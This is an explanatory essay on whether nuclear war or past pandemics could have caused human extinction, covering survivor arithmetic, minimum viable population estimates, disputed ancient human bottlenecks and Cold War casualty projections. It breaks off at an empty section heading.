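# Could nuclear war or past pandemics have caused human extinction?

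## What would it take for a hazard to threaten extinction?

Nuclear war and pandemics are among the most commonly cited threats to humanity's existence. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, while epidemics are older than writing, and single outbreaks have killed tens of millions of people. Humanity has survived both so far, but that leaves open whether either could have killed everyone.

The question matters to a current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) quotes a 2023 open letter in which many leading technologists listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some optimists find the comparison reassuring, since humanity survived the other two. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues from base rates that any estimate of the existential threat from a technology should start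 from zero. The explainer *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* sets out a similar argument based on the resilience of the species, and adds that many people would probably survive even a global nuclear war.

Critics reply that if neither nuclear war nor past pandemics could have killed everyone, surviving them is little reassurance about a danger that could. Both sides assume that neither could have caused extinction, and we can check that assumption without settling anything about AI.

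### Extinction, collapse and global catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being, or the survival of so few that the species dies out. Some researchers define it differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count only the disappearance of all living humans, and treat the loss of the ability to reproduce as a separate event. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, notes in a risk assessment for the US government that some researchers set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 people alive. Biology determines how many people the species would need to survive.

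Collapse means that most of the world loses its states, industry and long-distance trade, but people survive. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of people worldwide, whether or not any recovery follows. Published thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one of 10 million deaths and another of 10 percent of the world's population, which would be 800 million people today. RAND points out that global catastrophes have already happened by the lower threshold, including the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920.

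An extinction-level threat is a hazard that has a non-negligible chance of causing extinction if it occurs at its full realistic scale. This definition separates severity from likelihood. A very large asteroid impact may therefore qualify despite being extremely unlikely in any given century, while seasonal influenza, which is almost certain to occur every winter, does not.

US law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition also covers outcomes that permanently cut off humanity's potential while people remain alive. A writer who calls nuclear war an existential risk may therefore mean that it could cause a collapse with no recovery, without believing that it would kill everyone.

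### The arithmetic of survivors

About 8 billion people are alive. The table gives the result of killing various shares of them.

| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 800 million |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 7.992 billion | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 7.9992 billion | 800,000 |

After the second row, the number of deaths hardly changes, while the number of survivors falls tenfold at each step. Deaths measure how terrible a disaster is, but extinction depends on the number of survivors. A war that killed half of all people would be by far the worst event in history, yet it would leave as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s. Killing 90 percent would return the population to roughly its size in the mid-eighteenth century. Even if 99 percent died, there would be about as many survivors as there are people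 in Germany.

Reducing the world's population to 5,000 would take a death rate of about 99.99994 percent, or one survivor in every 1.6 million people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, similarly calculated in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would still leave more than 800,000 people alive.

The death tolls in the upper rows would still be intolerable, and the survivors might not stay alive. Eighty million people spread over a ruined world could keep dying for years. But anyone who argues that a hazard threatens extinction also has to explain what would cause those later deaths, because a large initial death toll does not explain them.

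### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

Raising the death toll from 99 percent of people to 99.99 percent is probably harder than reaching 99 percent, because the people still alive at that point live far from where the hazard struck, had some protection that others lacked, or heard about it in time.

The most obvious of these advantages is that humans are widely spread. They live in deserts, rainforests, Arctic coasts and remote islands, and a catastrophe would have to kill nearly all of them across that whole range to cause extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) adds that some people go months without outside contact and some have several years of stored food.

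Variation in the death rate between groups matters as much. Suppose a hazard kills 99.99 percent of a main group of 7.992 billion people, but only half of the remaining 8 million, who live in more protective conditions. About 800,000 people survive in the main group and 4 million in the smaller one, which therefore makes up five-sixths of the survivors. If the hazard instead killed 99.999 percent of the main group, survivors there would drop to 80,000, but the world total would fall only from 4.8 million to 4.1 million. Past a certain point, a higher death rate where most people live barely changes the total. The risk of extinction then depends on how deadly the hazard is in the places and among the people where it kills the smallest share.

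A disaster that takes weeks or months to spread also gives warning to people it has not yet reached. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, but that a key obstacle to extinction would remain because communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

These advantages don't always hold. A burst of gamma rays from a nearby star would give no useful warning. A disease with a long silent incubation could spread widely before anyone isolated themselves, and a deliberate killer could search for people in hiding. Remoteness doesn't much help people who rely on imported fuel, seed or medicine. Because survivors' odds depend on the particular hazard, each hazard has to be judged against specific tests.

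### Reach, lethality and persistence

Three tests cover the ways in which a hazard can fall short:

- Reach: does the hazard get to everyone?
- Lethality: does it kill those it reaches?
- Persistence: does it outlast stores and shelter?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues examine how a global catastrophe could lead to human extinction. They argue that to kill everyone directly, it must reach everyone, and they see three realistic ways for that to happen. It can be everywhere at once, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere. People can carry it with them, as they carry an infection. Or somebody can deliberately try to reach everyone. A catastrophe can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment for so long that people cannot feed themselves.

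The three tests interact, so to cause extinction by itself, a hazard must meet them in a combination that leaves no viable group anywhere. A cloud that blocked sunlight for a week would reach everyone but kill almost nobody, while the same cloud lasting ten years might starve billions. A short-lived poison might kill everyone in the open air but miss a submarine crew.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also put the matter as a formula. The probability p that a given hazard causes extinction is

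p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Reach, lethality and persistence all concern e. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Cold War carried a one in three chance of nuclear war and that any such war was certain to become a global catastrophe. If e was one in ten, the risk of extinction was one in thirty. If e was one in a thousand, it was one in three thousand. False alarms and narrow escapes are evidence about how likely a war was. They have no bearing on e, however frightening they were.

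Few hazards seem able to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that probably ended the dinosaurs, is thought to threaten human extinction, though some scholars expect some populations to survive. To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to spread to nearly all humans and be extremely lethal, or else make nearly everyone infertile, and ÓhÉigeartaigh is "aware of no credible work presenting plausible pathways". Nuclear war also appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

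The most serious complication is that a disaster that fails all three tests might still lead to extinction if another followed before people had recovered. For instance, a world wrecked by nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes such combinations seriously but still considers total extinction a very high bar, even for several threats together. As the review notes, these are expert judgments about unprecedented events, so they deserve less confidence than measurements.

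### The weapons and their numbers

A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. A fusion weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join, which allows far larger explosions. Yield is the energy of the explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton (Mt) is a million tons.

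Nuclear weapons vary widely in yield. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chart *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* lists the Hiroshima bomb at 0.015 Mt and the Nagasaki bomb at 0.021 Mt. The largest weapon the United States ever deployed, the B-41 bomb, had a yield of 25 Mt, nearly 1,700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield, the B-41 would have destroyed about 140 times the area. Many modest warheads therefore flatten more urban area than a few giant ones with the same total yield.

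The United States had an estimated 6 nuclear warheads in 1945, 369 in 1950 and 20,434 in 1960, according to the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Official figures released later differ somewhat. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) puts the US peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet Union was six to ten years behind in warhead numbers during the build-up, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated to 2026) puts the world peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

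Most of the decline came in the 1990s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, just over a sixth of the peak. Russia had 5,420, the United States 5,042, and China, in third place, 620. The total includes retired weapons awaiting dismantlement; about 9,745 warheads were available for military use. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose for the ninth year running.

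The US Department of Energy (1993) estimates that the total yield of the American arsenal peaked around 1960, several years before the number of warheads did. By 1993 the total yield had fallen to about a tenth of its maximum. The American total was well below the Soviet total from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

Present-day yields are much smaller. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists yields of 100 to 800 kilotons for the warheads on Russia's long-range missiles, some of them marked as uncertain. Multiplying the number of warheads of each type by their yield gives a total of 410 to 530 Mt for about 2,000 warheads, or 0.2 to 0.26 Mt each. Applying that average to the world's 9,745 usable warheads gives a crude estimate of 2,000 to 2,600 Mt. The United States deployed more than 500 B-41 bombs between 1960 and 1976.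 If all of them had been in service at once, their combined yield would have been over 12,500 Mt, around five times the estimate for all usable warheads today.

Vermeer's conclusion that nuclear weapons would most likely fall short of extinction concerns the roughly 12,000 warheads that exist now, so it cannot settle whether nuclear war could ever have killed everyone. The American arsenal had far more megatons in the early 1960s, which matters most for radioactive fallout, and there were far more warheads in the mid-1980s, which matters most for how many cities could burn. A war would not have delivered either total, because many warheads are in storage or awaiting dismantlement at any given time. In January 2026, only about 4,000 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. The relevant case is a full-scale exchange, meaning a war in which the United States and the Soviet Union (or Russia)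 use most of their deliverable weapons.

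## How few survivors could keep the species going?

A disaster that killed nearly everyone would end the species only if the survivors were too few to keep up their numbers. Researchers' estimates of the minimum range from about a hundred people to several thousand. The estimates differ partly because some are for a group that can last a couple of centuries, while others are for one that can keep its ability to evolve forever.

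### What goes wrong in a small population

Births and deaths are partly a matter of luck, which averages out among a million people but not among forty. If a group has ten children in a generation, there is about a one in nine chance that at least eight will be the same sex, so that at most two couples can form among them. With fifty children, the chance that at least forty will be the same sex is below one in 10,000. A few deaths in childbirth or one capsized boat can do similar damage to a small group.

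Inbreeding is a slower danger. Most people carry some harmful gene variants that have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene works. In a small group everyone soon becomes related, and children more often inherit the same faulty variant from both parents. Geneticists measure inbreeding with the inbreeding coefficient, F, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. For a child of first cousins, F is about 6 percent, and most such children are healthy.

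Wild species seem to suffer more from inbreeding than people do. *Genetics in conservation management* (Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) calculates that an inbreeding coefficient (F) of 5 percent lowers survival and reproduction by a combined 26 percent on average. It also cites a wildflower experiment in which a 5 percent rise in F raised the extinction rate of populations from 25 to 69 percent. Inbreeding does more harm under stress, so people in a ruined world might fare worse than the children of cousins do today.

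Small populations also lose genetic variation, which they need in order to adapt to new diseases and climates. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so some variants disappear by chance in every generation. The share of the original variation that remains after t generations is

(1 − 1/2N)^t

where N is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the number of people. If N is 50, the group loses 1 percent of its variation per generation and still has about 90 percent after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. If N is 500, it keeps about 99 percent.

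The formula also shows that the genetic danger comes mostly from staying small for many generations. A group that falls to an effective size of 10 for a single generation and then rebounds loses only 5 percent of its genetic variation, about half of what a group with an effective size of 50 loses over ten generations.

The risk of a second disaster is the hardest to quantify. An epidemic, a failed harvest or a fight could wipe out a genetically healthy group. These dangers also worsen each other, in what conservation biologists call an extinction vortex. A bad winter shrinks the group, the smaller group becomes more inbred, and its lower birth rate leaves it less able to recover from the next bad winter.

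### Why the head count misleads

Effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. It is usually smaller than the number of people alive, because real populations include children, old people and childless adults, and a few parents may have very large families. An uneven sex ratio lowers it further. With M breeding men and F breeding women, the effective size is 4MF/(M + F). This gives 100 for fifty men and fifty women, but only 36 for ten men and ninety women.

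Across wild species, the effective size averages 10 to 20 percent of the number of adults, according to Frankham and colleagues. Computer models in which family sizes vary only by chance give about 30 percent. A community of 500 people might therefore have an effective size of 50 to 150, probably closer to 150 if most adults have children.

### Thresholds and their assumptions

The best-known threshold is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. An effective population size of 50 was supposed to prevent serious inbreeding in the short term, which Franklin took to mean about five generations. This figure came from animal breeders' opinions and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals.

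The figure of 500 has a more explicit derivation. In each generation, mutation adds variation to a trait, while chance removes a fraction 1/2N of the existing variation. The gain and loss balance when N equals the existing variation divided by twice the amount mutation adds. If mutation adds a thousandth of the existing variation per generation, N is 500.

Frankham and colleagues argue for at least doubling both numbers. By their theory, a population needs an effective size of 142 to lose no more than 10 percent of its fitness over five generations. They settled on "at least 100" because the data are limited and natural selection may weed out some harmful variants. For the long term they recommend 1,000, because the variation that matters for survival and reproduction is easier to lose than Franklin assumed. Franklin and two co-authors defended the old rule the same year, and Frankham's team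 replied in *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*. Frankham's team expect a population below 1,000 to gradually lose its ability to cope with change, but they do not think it is doomed in the short or medium term.

These rules concern only genes. A minimum viable population is the smallest population that has a given chance of surviving threats of all kinds for a given time. The ecologist Mark Shaffer introduced the idea in 1981 and suggested a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, though he admitted this standard was arbitrary. Many later studies use a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans is also about 1,000 years.

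*Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) compares three large analyses that used this later standard. One covered 102 vertebrate species and found an average minimum viable population of 7,316 individuals. Another covered 1,198 populations of animals and plants and found a median of 1,181. The third, by the ecologist Lochran Traill and colleagues, combined published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169. Traill, Brook and colleagues later proposed 5,000 adults as a general target in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (2010).

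Flather and colleagues reject any universal number, with good reason. When they added error margins to the estimates for the 102 vertebrates, the margins ranged from 425 to 54,712 individuals, and for 60 percent of the species they did not include 5,000. The risk depends much more on whether a population is growing and what is killing it than on its size. Some animals have survived for a long time well below the thresholds. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used ancient DNA to show that a burrowing rodent in Patagonia fell from an effective size of about 95,000 females to fewer than 300, then persisted for at least 2,000 years.

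Simulations of human crews on very long space voyages give the lowest numbers. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) modelled a 6,300-year journey to a planet orbiting the nearest star and found that 98 people were enough for every simulated crew to survive. With 25 couples, about half the crews died out. In the model, the ship's managers reviewed the population every year, limited births and banned all inbreeding. The ban probably caused some of the failures, and real survivors would sooner marry a cousin than remain childless. But a spaceship that works for 6,300 years is far safer than a devastated planet. An earlier study with the same program, *HERITAGE* (2017), also simulated 200-year voyages without rules on who could have children. A small crew survived the journey, but about 20 percent of its members were inbred to some degree.

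The table converts the genetic rules into numbers of adults, using the 10 to 20 percent average for wild species.

| Proposal | Effective size | Number of individuals | What it is meant to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, short term | 50 | 250–500 | Little inbreeding for about five generations |
| Frankham and colleagues, short term | 100 | 500–1,000 | At most a 10% loss of fitness over five generations |
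| Franklin, long term | 500 | 2,500–5,000 | Lasting ability to evolve |
| Frankham and colleagues, long term | 1,000 | 5,000–10,000 | Lasting ability to evolve |
| Traill's cross-species median | – | 4,169 | 99% chance of lasting 40 generations |
| Space crew simulation | – | 98 | Survival for 6,300 years under strict breeding rules |

### Did human ancestors nearly die out 900,000 years ago?

If human ancestors once dwindled to a tiny population and recovered, that would be better evidence than any rule taken from other species. A population's fall to a small number of breeding individuals, called a bottleneck, leaves traces in the DNA of descendants. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded from the genomes of 3,154 living people that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years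 ago. Zimmer (2023), a science journalist, quoted their estimate that 98.7 percent of the ancestral population was lost at the start of the bottleneck.

At each point where people's DNA differs, researchers can count how many of the sampled genomes carry the newer variant. The site frequency spectrum records how many variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Past population sizes affect the mix of rare and common variants, because in a small population any two lines of descent meet in a common ancestor sooner. The team's program, FitCoal, calculates the spectrum that a given population history would produce and searches for the history whose spectrum best matches the observed one.

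However, very different population histories can produce almost the same tally. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) constructed a history with only a mild decline whose tally closely matched that of the severe bottleneck. They then simulated genetic data from the mild history. Two other programs, which use more of the information in a genome, roughly recovered the mild history. FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that was not in the simulation, even though the team had given FitCoal the exact tally, free of sampling noise.

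They also pointed out an oddity in the original result. According to Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, the 2023 study found the bottleneck directly in all 10 African populations but only a weak signal in the 40 non-African ones. A crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both groups, because they still shared ancestors then. Non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago.

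*Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a model without a bottleneck. The fossil record also gives the claim little support. In the Natural History Museum article *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer, a specialist in human origins, said that a severe global climate shock should have left a wider gap in the record than researchers find.

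FitCoal's developers still defend the method. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it against ten billion simulations. They found it much more accurate than mushi, the program Deng's team used to construct the mild history. When they simulated a bottleneck, FitCoal detected it but mushi did not. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) adds that the researchers now see no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

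That reply weakens the case against FitCoal, since errors in mushi could have affected the comparison. But the main complaint was that FitCoal can report bottlenecks that never happened, and showing that it detects real ones does not rule this out. The bottleneck claim remains unresolved and is too uncertain to support any conclusion about how close humans have come to extinction.

Caution is also needed because a population that splits into separate groups and later merges can leave the same traces in some kinds of genetic data as one that shrinks and grows. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) explains modern genomes with two ancestral populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. The model includes a strong bottleneck soon after the split, but only in the group that contributed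 about 80 percent of modern ancestry. The other group had an effective size of about 39,000, so the bottleneck in this model does not mean that the whole species nearly died out.

If Hu's team are right, a population with an effective size of about 1,280, and so probably several thousand individuals, lasted for 117,000 years with nothing better than stone tools. That would be rather encouraging evidence that a small number of survivors could keep the species going.

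### The rise and fall of the Toba hypothesis

The best-known story of near-extinction is more recent and concerns Toba, a volcano in Indonesia. It erupted about 74,000 years ago, in probably the largest eruption humans have ever witnessed. In the 1990s several researchers linked it to genetic signs that the human population had once been small. The University of Illinois' *Volcanic change* (2005) describes the theory of Stanley Ambrose, an anthropologist there. In his account, sulphurous haze caused a six-year volcanic winter, three-quarters of plant life may have died, and only a small population survived, mostly in equatorial Africa. The estimate of survivors was rough, since the article gives it as both "a few thousand" and 25,000.

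The hypothesis requires a severe winter in the places where people lived, and this is the part that the evidence supports least. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) examined mud from Lake Chala in eastern Africa, where a dark and a light layer settle each year. The light layers consist mostly of the remains of algae that bloom when cool, windy weather stirs the lake. Just above a film of Toba ash 0.3 millimetres thick, they found one unusually thick light layer, then thinner ones. They conclude that the eruption brought modest cooling and a sharp drought that lasted less than two years. One lake can't show what happened across the whole planet, but Lake Chala is in the region where Ambrose proposed that people barely survived.

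The genetic argument that a volcanic eruption caused a population crash has weakened too. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* compared genomes from four populations and found that all four declined at some point between 120,000 and 30,000 years ago. The Khoisan of southern Africa kept 74 percent of their earlier effective size, while Europeans and East Asians fell to 8 or 9 percent of theirs. A small group leaving Africa would produce much the same contrast without an eruption.

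The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The so-called Toba bottleneck didn't happen*, quotes a paper by Chad Yost and colleagues that says the Toba catastrophe hypothesis has been falsified. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that recent evidence makes a near-extinction unlikely. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia*, published in 2026, still cites a Toba bottleneck and suggests that people in south-east Arabia may have died out, though this could have happened without endangering the species.

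### What happened to real founding groups

Small groups have started new populations many times, so we have evidence besides ancient genomes. Geneticists call this a founder event, in which a few ancestors give rise to a large population after a disaster or, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetic bottlenecks* (2022) notes, through isolation on an island. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* finds particularly strong signs of small ancestral numbers over the past 1,000 generations in the peoples of the Americas and Oceania, as their history of settlement would lead us to expect.

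Genetic estimates of the first Americans' effective population size range from less than a hundred to a few thousand. Their descendants numbered in the tens of millions by 1492. Polynesians reached New Zealand in about 1300, and estimates of the number of founding women, based on DNA passed down through mothers, range from about 50 to a little over 200. When James Cook arrived in 1769, there were probably around 100,000 Māori.

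Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific is a more extreme case. Nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled there in 1790 with 18 Polynesians, most of them women. Within about a decade, murder, accidents and illness had killed all but one of the men. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the community had grown to nearly 200, a rate of about 3 percent a year. At that rate, 500 people would become a million in about 260 years, before they had time to lose much genetic variation.

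However, Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn before the mutineers, who found their stone tools and carvings but no people. Archaeologists think that settlers there and on nearby Henderson Island depended on trade with the more populous island of Mangareva, and that their communities dwindled after the voyages stopped. Nobody knows whether the last of them died on the islands or sailed away.

Larger groups have also died out. Neanderthals had survived ice ages across western Eurasia, but they still disappeared. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the effective population size of the last Neanderthals fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its minimum around 42,000 years ago, near the time they disappeared.

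Past founding groups show that a hundred or so people can be enough, but we can't work out from them how often a group that size would survive. Successful founders are easy to count because they have descendants, while many failed groups must have left little or no trace. The successful ones also had advantages that survivors of a catastrophe might lack. Most arrived in places with plenty of food, and settlers on a planned voyage were probably fit, skilled and young enough to have children.

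### A working range

A reasonable estimate is 500 to 5,000 people in one connected group. Five hundred people would probably meet Franklin's short-term threshold and could survive a few bad years if they could then feed themselves and grow in number. Five thousand would come close to most of the long-term thresholds and would have a good chance even if growth were slow. A group of 100 might survive in a favorable environment, but a single epidemic could wipe it out. These figures are a judgment based on other species, simulations and a handful of islands, and they assume the land can still support people.

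If 5,000 survivors were split into 100 groups of 50 that never met, each group would lose genetic variation much faster than a connected population of 5,000. Assuming the effective size is 30 percent of the head count, each small group would have an effective size of 15 and lose about 29 percent of its variation in ten generations, compared with about 0.3 percent for a single group of 5,000. Some of the small groups would run out of young women or men long before ten generations had passed, and a group of fifty men would die out unless it found women.

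A large advantage of scattering is that a local disaster cannot kill everyone. If each of the 100 groups had a 10 percent chance of lasting, independent of the others, the chance that at least one lasted would be over 99.99 percent. But their chances would not be independent if the same cold or famine affected them all, and a single surviving group of 50 would still be precarious. Survivors would have the best prospects if the groups stayed apart while the danger lasted and then found each other within a few generations. Genetic variants that one group has lost often survive in another, so having children across groups would undo much of the inbreeding.

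## How many people did Cold War governments expect a nuclear war to kill?

Around 1960, American officials mostly expected a nuclear war to kill between 150 and 250 million people, or 5 to 8 percent of everyone alive. The highest official figure anyone has described from those years is about 600 million, a fifth of humanity. A few thousand survivors might be enough to keep the species going, and every published estimate by a Cold War government implies far more survivors than that. Most of these death tolls were probably too low, largely because of how planners calculated them.

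### How planners counted the dead

Planners assigned one or more warheads to each target on a list and chose a yield and a height for each explosion. They drew rings of decreasing blast pressure around each explosion, laid the rings over a population map, applied a death rate to each ring and added up the deaths. The death rates came largely from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the pattern of deaths had matched the pattern of blast pressure fairly well.

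The World Health Organization's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987) describes the damage at different distances from a 1 Mt bomb that explodes 2.4 kilometres above a city. The blast levels reinforced concrete 1.3 kilometres away, reduces small houses to debris at 4.8 kilometres and sends glass flying at 18.6 kilometres. Pressure alone kills few people. Most blast deaths happen when a building falls on people or the wind throws them against something solid. About a third of the bomb's energy leaves as a flash of heat, which burns people in the open and starts fires.

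A simpler method replaces the rings with a single lethal area, chosen so that the number of people who survive inside it equals the number who die outside it. For the blast from a 1 Mt bomb, this area is about 100 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 5.6 kilometres. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, that means 500,000 deaths.

Each extra bomb on the same city kills fewer people than the last. A study of London, which had about 7 million people, found that 5.35 Mt would kill 68 percent of them and 10.35 Mt would kill 90 percent, so nearly doubling the attack would raise the toll by about a third. These figures exclude deaths from spreading fires, hunger or disease.

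Estimates of fallout deaths depend on more assumptions. An explosion normally produces local fallout only if its fireball touches the ground, which for a 1 Mt bomb means exploding below about 860 metres. The same bomb does the most blast damage when it explodes at about 3,200 metres, which is normally too high to produce local fallout. For each ground burst, planners modelled where the wind would carry the debris and what radiation dose a person outdoors would receive. They then divided that dose by a protection factor, which is about 3 for an ordinary house, 10 or more for many basements and 1,000 for a good shelter.

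The last step was to compare the result with the dose that kills half the people who receive it. Older studies put this dose at 4.5 to 6 grays (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation). New work on Hiroshima suggested that the figure would be considerably lower in wartime, and later studies tried values as low as 2.5 grays.

These assumptions can affect the estimated death toll more than the total megatonnage does. A Princeton group modelled a 1,342 Mt Soviet attack on American nuclear forces and estimated 4 to 14 million radiation deaths, depending on the wind and the lethal dose. A Milan group modelled a war in Europe with only 98 Mt and estimated 42 to 79 million. Europe is more crowded, and the Milan group assumed mostly ground bursts and poorer shelter.

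### How quickly local fallout fades

Local fallout lands within about a day, up to several hundred kilometres downwind, and carries about half of the radioactivity from a ground burst. The World Health Organization estimates that a single 1 Mt ground burst could give a lethal dose of radiation to anyone who stayed outdoors within an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. That is about twenty times the lethal area for blast.

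Fresh fallout is a mixture of hundreds of radioactive isotopes. The short-lived ones give off most of the early radiation and soon disappear, so the dose rate drops steeply at first and then more slowly. As a rule of thumb, it falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. As a formula, this is roughly

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where t is the time in hours and R₁ is the dose rate after one hour.

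| Time since the explosion | Dose rate compared with the first hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 |
| 7 hours | 1/10 |
| 49 hours (about 2 days) | 1/100 |
| 343 hours (about 2 weeks) | 1/1,000 |

Suppose the dose rate at some spot is 1 gray per hour one hour after the explosion. A person who stayed outdoors there would receive about 3.4 grays over the first two weeks, two-thirds of it on the first day, and might well die. Someone who spent those two weeks in a basement with a protection factor of 10 would receive 0.34 grays, too little to make most people ill. If they then lived outdoors, they would receive about 0.6 grays more by the end of six months, slowly enough for the body to repair much of the damage.

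At a spot with ten times as much fallout, about half the people in the same basement might die. Two weeks of shelter would not be enough there, because living outdoors afterwards would add a dose of about 6 grays by the end of six months. Survivors would have to move away or spend most of their time indoors.

The rule becomes less accurate after several months, and it fails if a bomb hits a nuclear reactor, whose contents decay more slowly. But local fallout is mainly dangerous in the first weeks and months, on land downwind of the targets. People on other continents would largely escape it.

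### American estimates around 1960

The most detailed estimates came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that briefed the president each year on the likely results of a war with the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises the declassified parts of its reports. In 1954 a forerunner of the group estimated that a Soviet bomber attack would kill up to 9.6 million people in American industrial areas, but hydrogen bombs soon made that figure obsolete.

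The 1958 report described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1961 with 553 weapons totaling 2,186 Mt. In this scenario, the attack killed 50 million of America's 179 million people. The United States struck back at every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and aimed 100 Mt at Moscow alone. The retaliation killed 71 million people at once, and the death toll reached 196 million after 30 days.

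The 1959 report estimated that a war in 1962, with American forces having 48 hours to prepare, would kill 60 million Americans within a year and 96 million people in the Soviet Union. Fallout would cause more than half the deaths in each country. In July 1961 the group told President Kennedy that it expected a war in 1963 to kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, and 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month.

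Those studies covered hypothetical wars, but the United States also had an actual war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, which combined the separate nuclear plans of its armed services for the first time. In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of those services, calculated that an attack with the full force would kill 108 million of the 217 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million of the 650 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The Joint Chiefs gave the Soviet share as 54 percent, but 108 million is about 50 percent of 217 million.

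### The 600 million deaths

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, remembered a much higher figure. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) describes drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in the spring of 1961 about how many people in the Soviet Union and China would die if the United States carried out its war plans. The Joint Chiefs replied with a graph showing deaths rising from 275 million within hours to 325 million after six months.

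When asked a follow-up question about the rest of the world, the Joint Chiefs added roughly 100 million deaths in eastern Europe, up to 100 million in western Europe from fallout, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in nearby countries such as Finland, Afghanistan and India. The total was about 600 million, not counting deaths from any Soviet retaliation. The world then had 3 billion people, according to Ellsberg, quoted by Democracy Now!

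Nobody has found the document. Burr (2023), a historian at the National Security Archive, notes that many Pentagon records from the period remain unprocessed, so it may still turn up. The figure for the Soviet Union and China is about 50% higher than the 212 million in the Joint Chiefs' June estimate, but later fallout deaths might explain the difference.

The figure of 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe is harder to explain, because the Soviet Union's allies there had only about 100 million people, almost all of whom would have had to die. The June estimate for Poland was 2.6 million casualties out of about 30 million people. That estimate may have left out fallout from strikes on other countries, but a gap this large suggests that 600 million was at best a crude estimate.

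### Later and foreign estimates

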